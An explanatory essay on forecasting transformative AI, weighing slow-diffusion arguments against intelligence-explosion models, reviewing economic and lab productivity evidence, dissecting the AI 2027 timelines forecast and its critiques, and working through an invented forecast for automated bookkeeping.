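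Reaching the milestone in mathematics also required little beyond what the benchmark measured. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough on its own, much as detecting a gravitational-wave signal was enough once the detector was sufficiently sensitive. Practical uses are further off. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he expects some to follow once people or AI systems understand and apply the ideas.

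Software lies between the two. Computers can test whether code works, so AI improved at coding early and quickly, but a maintainer still has to judge whether the code is worth keeping. Better tests could let computers make more of that judgment. Until they do, software forecasts should measure acceptance by maintainers wherever those figures exist.

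## Asking what stands between capable AI and a transformed economy

An AI that can do an accountant's work has no effect on the economy until accountants or their clients use it. Even if the capability trend is real and continues for years, transformative AI would still need several things that benchmarks don't measure, much as a fusion plant needs more than a hot plasma. Some people expect these gaps to take decades to close, while others expect AI to close them itself.

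### The gaps

| Gap | Why it takes time | What better AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | Firms have to reorganise work and retrain staff | Products could require less reorganisation |
| Reliability | Someone has to check work that is often wrong | AI could make fewer mistakes and catch more of them |
| Physical work | Companies have to build and install robots | AI could design and control better robots |
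| Experiments | Patients, crops and materials respond at their own pace | Researchers could choose fewer, better experiments |
| Regulation | Agencies need evidence, and new laws need votes | AI could prepare the evidence faster |
| Slow tasks | One unfinished step holds up the rest | AI could learn the step or find a way round it |

Physical work is a large obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of American job tasks need a person or a robot on site. Reliability matters even for remote work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic halved its forecast of AI's contribution to productivity after counting how often its Claude models failed at real tasks.

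People can work on several gaps at once, so the delays don't simply add up. But one gap can hold up another. For example, a regulator may want evidence from hospitals while the hospitals wait for the regulator's approval before trying the product.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that how fast AI transforms the economy will depend on how fast it spreads through society. They compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet, and call it normal because they expect people and institutions to absorb it gradually, as they did those technologies.

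Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Benchmarks mostly measure invention. Narayanan adds in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

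Electric power is the standard precedent. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that older factories used belts to drive their machines from one large central engine. Electric motors allowed a better layout, but owners had to redesign the whole factory to get it. Most didn't do so until after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first public power stations opened.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is one hospital, and growing demand for scans could hide some replacement of doctors by AI. But it shows that an employer can adopt AI eagerly and still need more of the people AI was supposed to replace.

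*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that they distrust forecasts based on capability alone because a technology's social effects depend on how people use it. For instance, AI companions surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation did not materialise.

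This argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. If hospitals and courts can only change as fast as the people in them, a model that is twice as capable may not reach them much sooner.

### The case that AI closes the gaps itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents the opposing view. Its co-authors include Hinton, who has withdrawn his prediction about radiologists, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. An intelligence explosion here means that AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less.

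Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI that can do research adds to the research workforce, which then builds better AI, which adds to the workforce again. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI's capacity could match the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all its capacity this way.

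Such a workforce could work on the gaps directly by making AI more reliable, designing better robots and choosing more informative experiments. The precedent of electricity may be misleading, because electric motors could not redesign the factories that were slow to adopt them. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other new technologies years or decades earlier.

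But they also concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because of slow experiments, supply chains and regulation. Their view therefore combines the claim that AI research will accelerate sharply with the claim that the resulting AI will then transform the rest of the economy. The growth models mainly address the first claim.

### The assumption about substitution

The results of these models depend heavily on how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the tasks must come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If σ is higher, researchers can compensate, for example by running many crude experiments instead of designing one good one.

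Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that those people could achieve if AI had unlimited computing power. Compared with the same people working without AI, and for σ below 1, it is

maximum gain = (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
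| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 4.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

The column for σ = 0 is Amdahl's law with an unlimited number of processors. When σ is 1 or more, there is no upper limit.

If σ is below 1, partial automation can't make growth accelerate forever, however good AI becomes at its tasks. As those tasks get cheaper, the human ones take up more of the total cost and eventually limit how fast the economy grows. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones therefore treated full automation as the condition for explosive growth. This is the bottleneck argument in mathematical form, and it applies to an economy as well as to a laboratory.

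The usual reply is that α keeps rising. At σ = 0.5, each halving of the human share quadruples the maximum gain. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks. But nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Computing power could be a bottleneck even if AI did every task, since researchers need it to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Their estimate depends heavily on the economic model used. If the model accounts for experiments getting larger as the best AI systems grow, σ, which measures this substitution, is about 0, so extra researchers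 achieve little without more chips.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Even fully automated research would face diminishing returns, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Chan and colleagues use this model, which leaves out limits on computing power and data:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, which also determines the size of the AI workforce, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

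Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Less than two months later, the equation gives infinitely good software. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then, but nobody knows when.

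The estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow rather than accelerate. Computing power was also growing rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some gains attributed to software research may have depended on bigger machines. The calculation shows that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the limited data, but it is much weaker evidence that one will happen.

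### What the economic figures measure

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman, an economist, put the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's forecasting model. That spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of it went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom brought the estimated effect to about 0.6%.

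This figure measures demand from construction and share prices, and the simulation leaves out any work that AI does. The 0.3% would be the same if the finished data centres stood idle, so it can't show which view is right. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Investment mostly reflects what companies expect. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American spending between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year, which would be a larger share of the economy than the country's railway boom. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from such spending and find that it fits a possible boom in which productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. Companies have invested heavily on that expectation, but telecom companies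 did the same with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

Revenue is a better proxy for use, because customers have to pay. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's passed $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, eight times the two companies' combined revenue, though other companies use those data centres too. Revenue measures only what customers pay, which may be more or less than they gain.

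The evidence so far on how firms use AI favours slow diffusion. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity appeared small. The review attributed the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

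The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson interprets the same rise differently. He believes productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from earlier investment in AI, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). His argument relies on a "J-curve", in which measured productivity falls while firms spend time and money on reorganising, and the gains come later. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) uses the same idea and notes that demand from AI companies has already raised the prices of some inputs, such as memory chips.

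The J-curve is plausible, but it makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they could mean that the gains are still coming or that there won't be many. One good year can't show the cause either. Even if AI was responsible, a doubling is less than the three- to fivefold rise Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed as the threshold for transformative AI, although they used a stricter measure of productivity.

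### What Anthropic's figures measure

The case for an intelligence explosion rests on evidence from inside AI companies. The table shows Anthropic's own figures, followed by an outside estimate from METR.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80% of code, May 2026 | Share of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems that Claude wrote | Who decided what to build |
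| 8 times as much code, spring 2026 | Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Whether the extra code is useful |
| 4 times the output, March 2026 | Median guess by 130 research staff about the effect of AI | A comparison group working without AI |
| 26% of research and development, August 2026 | Work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, as rated by Anthropic's models | AI's help with work that people led |
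| 1.9 times the old pace, since October 2025 | Growth in Anthropic's version of the capability index | Work without clear answers |

All five are proxies. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain was probably somewhat lower than the fourfold figure from the staff survey. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Chan and colleagues note that the figure was 1% in March. Such a fast rise is striking even if the models that rated the work scored it too highly.

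Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that the eightfold rise in code means engineers now use code in place of other work or write much more code of lower value. For example, they might build and test ideas that they would once have rejected after some thought. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each useful piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even instant coding could then only double their output.

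METR's estimate comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR staff concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning.

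In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers roughly tenfold. Larger training runs account for part of the progress, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important and σ is 1, as Cotra assumes, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings the estimate to roughly ten.

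Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would double AI progress, and interprets Anthropic's analysis as implying that it would take about a fortyfold speed-up. If σ is close to 0, no speed-up in labour would be enough without more computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This is some evidence that researchers' work can partly replace computing power, at least for now.

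Cotra's tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26%, because the formula above implies that automating 26% of tasks could multiply research output by at most 1.8 when σ = 0.5. The most likely explanation is that AI also greatly speeds up work that people still lead, which the 26% figure doesn't count. Cotra's estimate could also be too high.

Human judgment may be the next bottleneck. Anthropic expects human review to hold back development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It has started to automate review, and found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic also asked Claude models what to do next at 129 points where its researchers had made a poor choice. A judge, itself a Claude model, preferred the AI's suggestion to the human choice 51% of the time for a model from November 2025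 and 64% for one from April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

The evidence suggests that AI research is accelerating, though it is uncertain by how much. There is still almost no evidence that this acceleration shortens clinical trials, speeds up construction or makes firms reorganise sooner.

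### Observations that would tell the two views apart

Slow growth in 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, but it also fits the opposing view, that the largest effects will come only after AI has taken over most AI research. The two views' predictions differ clearly only for later years.

| What to observe | If AI closes the gaps | If diffusion sets the pace | When to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
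| Pace of AI progress, now about twice the old rate | Keeps rising, to five times or more | No firm prediction | End of 2027 |
| AI research projects that take experts months | AI completes most of them alone | People still choose the projects and check the results | Mid-2028 |
| Productivity growth across the economy | At least three times its historical average | Close to its usual range | 2030 to 2032 |
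| Time needed to test drugs or automate building work | Falls sharply within a few years | Falls gradually | Early 2030s |

The first two dates come from people who expect rapid change. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, or by November 2027. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The later dates and the fivefold figure are judgments that allow some time for new AI to reach the economy.

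If AI leads 90% of Anthropic's research at the end of 2027 but progress is still only twice as fast as before, that would suggest that computing power or the remaining human tasks are limiting research. It would also be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion soon. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, so outsiders may be able to check both figures.

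A tenfold acceleration would confirm the first claim in the case for an intelligence explosion, but it would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about the speed of adoption. The best evidence against them would be large productivity gains in several physical or heavily regulated industries within two or three years of the AI that made them possible. American productivity figures for 2027 will probably do little to settle the disagreement, because both views allow for small effects by then, and statisticians often revise the figures.

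## Writing the forecast

People who expect AI to close the gaps itself and people who expect firms to take decades to adopt it can both write their forecasts in a form that others can check. A complete forecast states a milestone that outsiders could judge, a metric and the reason for choosing it, a range for the threshold, the causes of the trend, how long each gap will take to close, a comparison with earlier forecasts, and the results that would change the estimate. In April 2025 two forecasters published an unusually detailed attempt at such a forecast for AI, and others soon published thorough critiques of it.

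### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, although their medians were somewhat later. The dates drew on *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

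The definition is precise, but only the company could tell whether an AI had met it. The forecast also assumed certain conditions, including no deliberate slowdown. Forecasters can easily leave such conditions vague. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the same group later noticed its documents implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its members were assuming there would be none.

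Lifland and Jurkovic chose RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR, as their metric. The problems resemble the daily work of AI engineers and allow scores well above the usual human level. People typically scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI at the time scored about 0.6. The threshold was 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach. An S-curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

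They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack. The table shows how many months they allowed for closing each gap, with 80% ranges for Lifland's figures. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | Lifland's median | Lifland's range | FutureSearch's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks, up to about a month of human work | 18 | 2–144 | 12.7 |
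| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 0.8–45 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 0.5–4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5–6 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 1–48 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 1–30 | 14.7 |

Each stage includes all the earlier ones, so the method adds the times. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. These are months at the 2024 pace of progress, and the simulation shortened them on the assumption that AI would speed up its own development. Lifland thought algorithms would be improving 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived. His median arrival date was December 2028, while FutureSearch's was 2032.

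### What the critics found

The most thorough criticism came from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One target was the shape of the curve for time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40 to 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

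4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

The choice of curve matters most for the simpler of the two methods in *Timelines Forecast*, which extended time horizons directly and had no separate gaps. Lifland set the threshold for this method at ten working years, about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Those doublings take 73 months if each takes 4.5 months, but only 37 if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. The curve affects the result less in the benchmarks-and-gaps method because the horizon doesn't have to grow as much.

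That method also had problems. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment, not the S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The curve itself depended on a guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit suggested that scores had almost stopped rising already. That is no more believable, since METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, but it shows how little the data constrained the curve. The gap times were mostly guesses about systems that did not exist yet. The forecast also depended heavily on an assumed speed-up from AI, and removing that assumption delayed Lifland's median by four years.

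titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the time-horizon data, to show how little the data constrained the forecast. The dates they implied for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that forecasts of this kind have been unreliable because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones on their list. A reply concedes that people once thought chess required general intelligence. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for unlisted gaps, but nobody knows how to choose between Lifland's estimate of 5.5 months and FutureSearch's of 14.7. A reference class could have helped, but the method didn't include one. Lifland partly made up for this by setting his overall median at 2030, later than his model's.

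### Replies and repairs

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they admitted a bug in how the simulation increased the speed-up from AI. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the simulation had research on algorithms running about 3.1 times as fast as without AI, but Lifland had intended about 1.9 times. Fixing this moved the median of the simpler method by nine months. All the corrections together, which involved no new AI results, moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They also moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps method to March 2030.

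They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that a time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. They also replied to the nanosecond test that the Reddit user had shortened the starting horizon but left the doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, an AI with a much shorter horizon should start with a much longer doubling time.

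The second answer is convincing. The first shows that growth must speed up eventually if such an AI is possible, but not that it would by 2027. Lifland himself expected the effect to become substantial only for tasks that take people weeks or months, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive for short tasks.

The two sides disagree more deeply about whether to publish such a model at all. According to titotal, a model needs strong theory or a good fit to data before anyone bases decisions on it. The reply argues that people have to make decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of making the model, but giving a median month and an 80% range can make guesses look like measurements. *Timelines Forecast* did at least publish its guesses, which allowed titotal to find the errors.

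### How the forecast stands in December 2026

The superhuman coder has not arrived, and the original median is still two years away. The first 80% range ran from December 2025 to after 2050, so the forecast will be hard to prove wrong. The scenario built on the forecast made predictions that are easier to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% predicted, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. At 65% of the pace, a step predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

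Lifland's medians have moved both ways since 2025, as has the milestone.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (model only) | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder (revised model only) | March 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

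A company would rather have the Superhuman AI Researcher than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Building such a system is harder than automating coding, so the latest forecast has moved earlier by even more than the difference in dates.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give METR's study of Anthropic as the main reason for the update. They take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

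The surprise is good evidence that the August model predicted too slow a pace. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because it comes mainly from one company and METR's range is wide. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and could not establish why their model had failed. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of them rely on the same recent speed-up.

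The original list of gaps has proved more accurate than the dates. Lifland wrote in 2025 that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that it had affected real work less than he expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the easily checked software tasks that take people years. Its forecast for 90% reliability was a horizon of only hours or days. The gap in the table for vague goals and missing tests was real, and AI companies are still working on it.

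### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster in Denmark wants to know when AI will keep the accounts of small firms. The milestone could read: "In one calendar month, at least 1,000 Danish firms with fewer than 50 employees file accounts that no person has prepared or checked. An auditors' association with no stake in the accounting software samples these accounts and finds no more errors than in accounts kept by people."

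The forecaster tracks the length of bookkeeping task that AI completes correctly 80% of the time, because longer tasks involve more of what makes real accounts difficult, such as missing receipts. That length is one hour today and doubles every 5 months. The threshold is uncertain because a tidy firm's monthly accounts might take a person 8 hours and a chaotic firm's 128. The AI therefore needs between 3 and 7 doublings, or 15 to 35 months.

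The trend depends on developers finding more bookkeeping tasks with checkable answers to train on. If they run short, it will slow. The forecaster also lists three gaps:

| Gap | Months |
| --- | --- |
| Secure access to firms' bank and sales records | 1–6 |
| Errors rare enough that nobody needs to check | 2–12 |
| Acceptance by insurers and the tax office | 3–18 |

Closing the gaps one at a time takes 6 to 36 months in total. If that work begins only after the metric reaches its threshold, the milestone is 21 to 71 months away. Other assumptions give different ranges.

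| Assumption | Earliest (months) | Latest (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps closed one at a time, after the threshold | 21 | 71 |
| Gaps closed side by side, after the threshold | 18 | 53 |
| Gaps closed one at a time, starting today | 15 | 36 |
| As in the first row, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 20 | 62 |
| As in the first row, but each doubling takes 10 months | 36 | 106 |

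Starting work on the gaps today brings the latest date forward by 35 months. Using the accelerating curve, much disputed in the debate over *AI 2027*, brings it forward by only 9 months, because the acceleration has little time to build up over 7 doublings. The forecaster would therefore learn more by asking whether anyone has approached the tax office than by refining the curve.

The extremes in the first row occur only if everything goes well or badly at once, which is unlikely if the delays are unrelated. But a shortage of money could slow the trend and lengthen every gap, and Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this by making their gaps tend to run long or short together.

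The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, of which 33 came true and 13 partly did. This record is a loose comparison, because a four-year range is easier to hit than a yes-or-no prediction for the next year, but it is still a reason not to put 95% on the range. The forecaster might settle on 75%, with 10% for an earlier date and 15% for a later one or never.

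The middle case, with 5 doublings and 15 months of gaps, gives 40 months. A forecast written in December 2026 would be: "This will most likely happen around April 2030, with a 75% chance that it happens between September 2028 and November 2032."

The forecast should also name the results that would change it. If it is right, the AI will handle four-hour tasks after ten months. If the AI handles only two-hour tasks by then, the doubling time has been 10 months, and the forecaster should move towards the last row of the table. If the tax office approves unchecked accounts next spring, the delay in the first row shrinks by up to 18 months.

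### Errors in both directions

A forecast can predict too early a date if the forecaster counts the speed-up from AI twice. Recent data already include whatever help AI gives its developers, so someone who fits an accelerating curve to those data and then multiplies progress by a further factor for AI's help may be double-counting it. In *AI 2027*'s simulations, even the curve labelled "exponential" rose faster than exponentially once the speed-up from AI was included. A forecast can also be too early if it assumes that work on a gap has started when nobody has funded it.

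Forecasters can also count a gap twice, which makes the predicted date too late. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably replace the company's coders. For the simpler method, he raised the threshold to ten years on METR's tasks, largely because those tasks leave out difficulties of real work. Anyone who uses the ten-year threshold and then adds months for the same difficulties counts them twice.

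A more common mistake on this side is to treat every gap as permanent. In 2025, AI agents doing freelance projects struggled to use ordinary desktop programs, but by mid-2026 newer agents could operate many of them. A list of things AI can't do doesn't include how long each gap will last. Someone who believes a gap will last 20 years should write that down, along with what they would expect to see after two years if they were wrong.

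People also move the threshold after AI has passed it. If 1,000 Danish firms file good accounts prepared by AI and checked by nobody, a sceptic may reply that real accounting means advising the owner. That may be true, but it is a new milestone. The forecaster should mark the old forecast as correct and write another for financial advice.

Changing a threshold before AI reaches it can be sensible if the forecaster has learned something about what the milestone requires. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brought the date forward by about six months. He may have been right, but an impressive model can also tempt a forecaster to lower the threshold without learning anything new about the milestone.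 If forecasters wrote down in advance which results would justify a lower threshold, readers could better judge whether a change was warranted.
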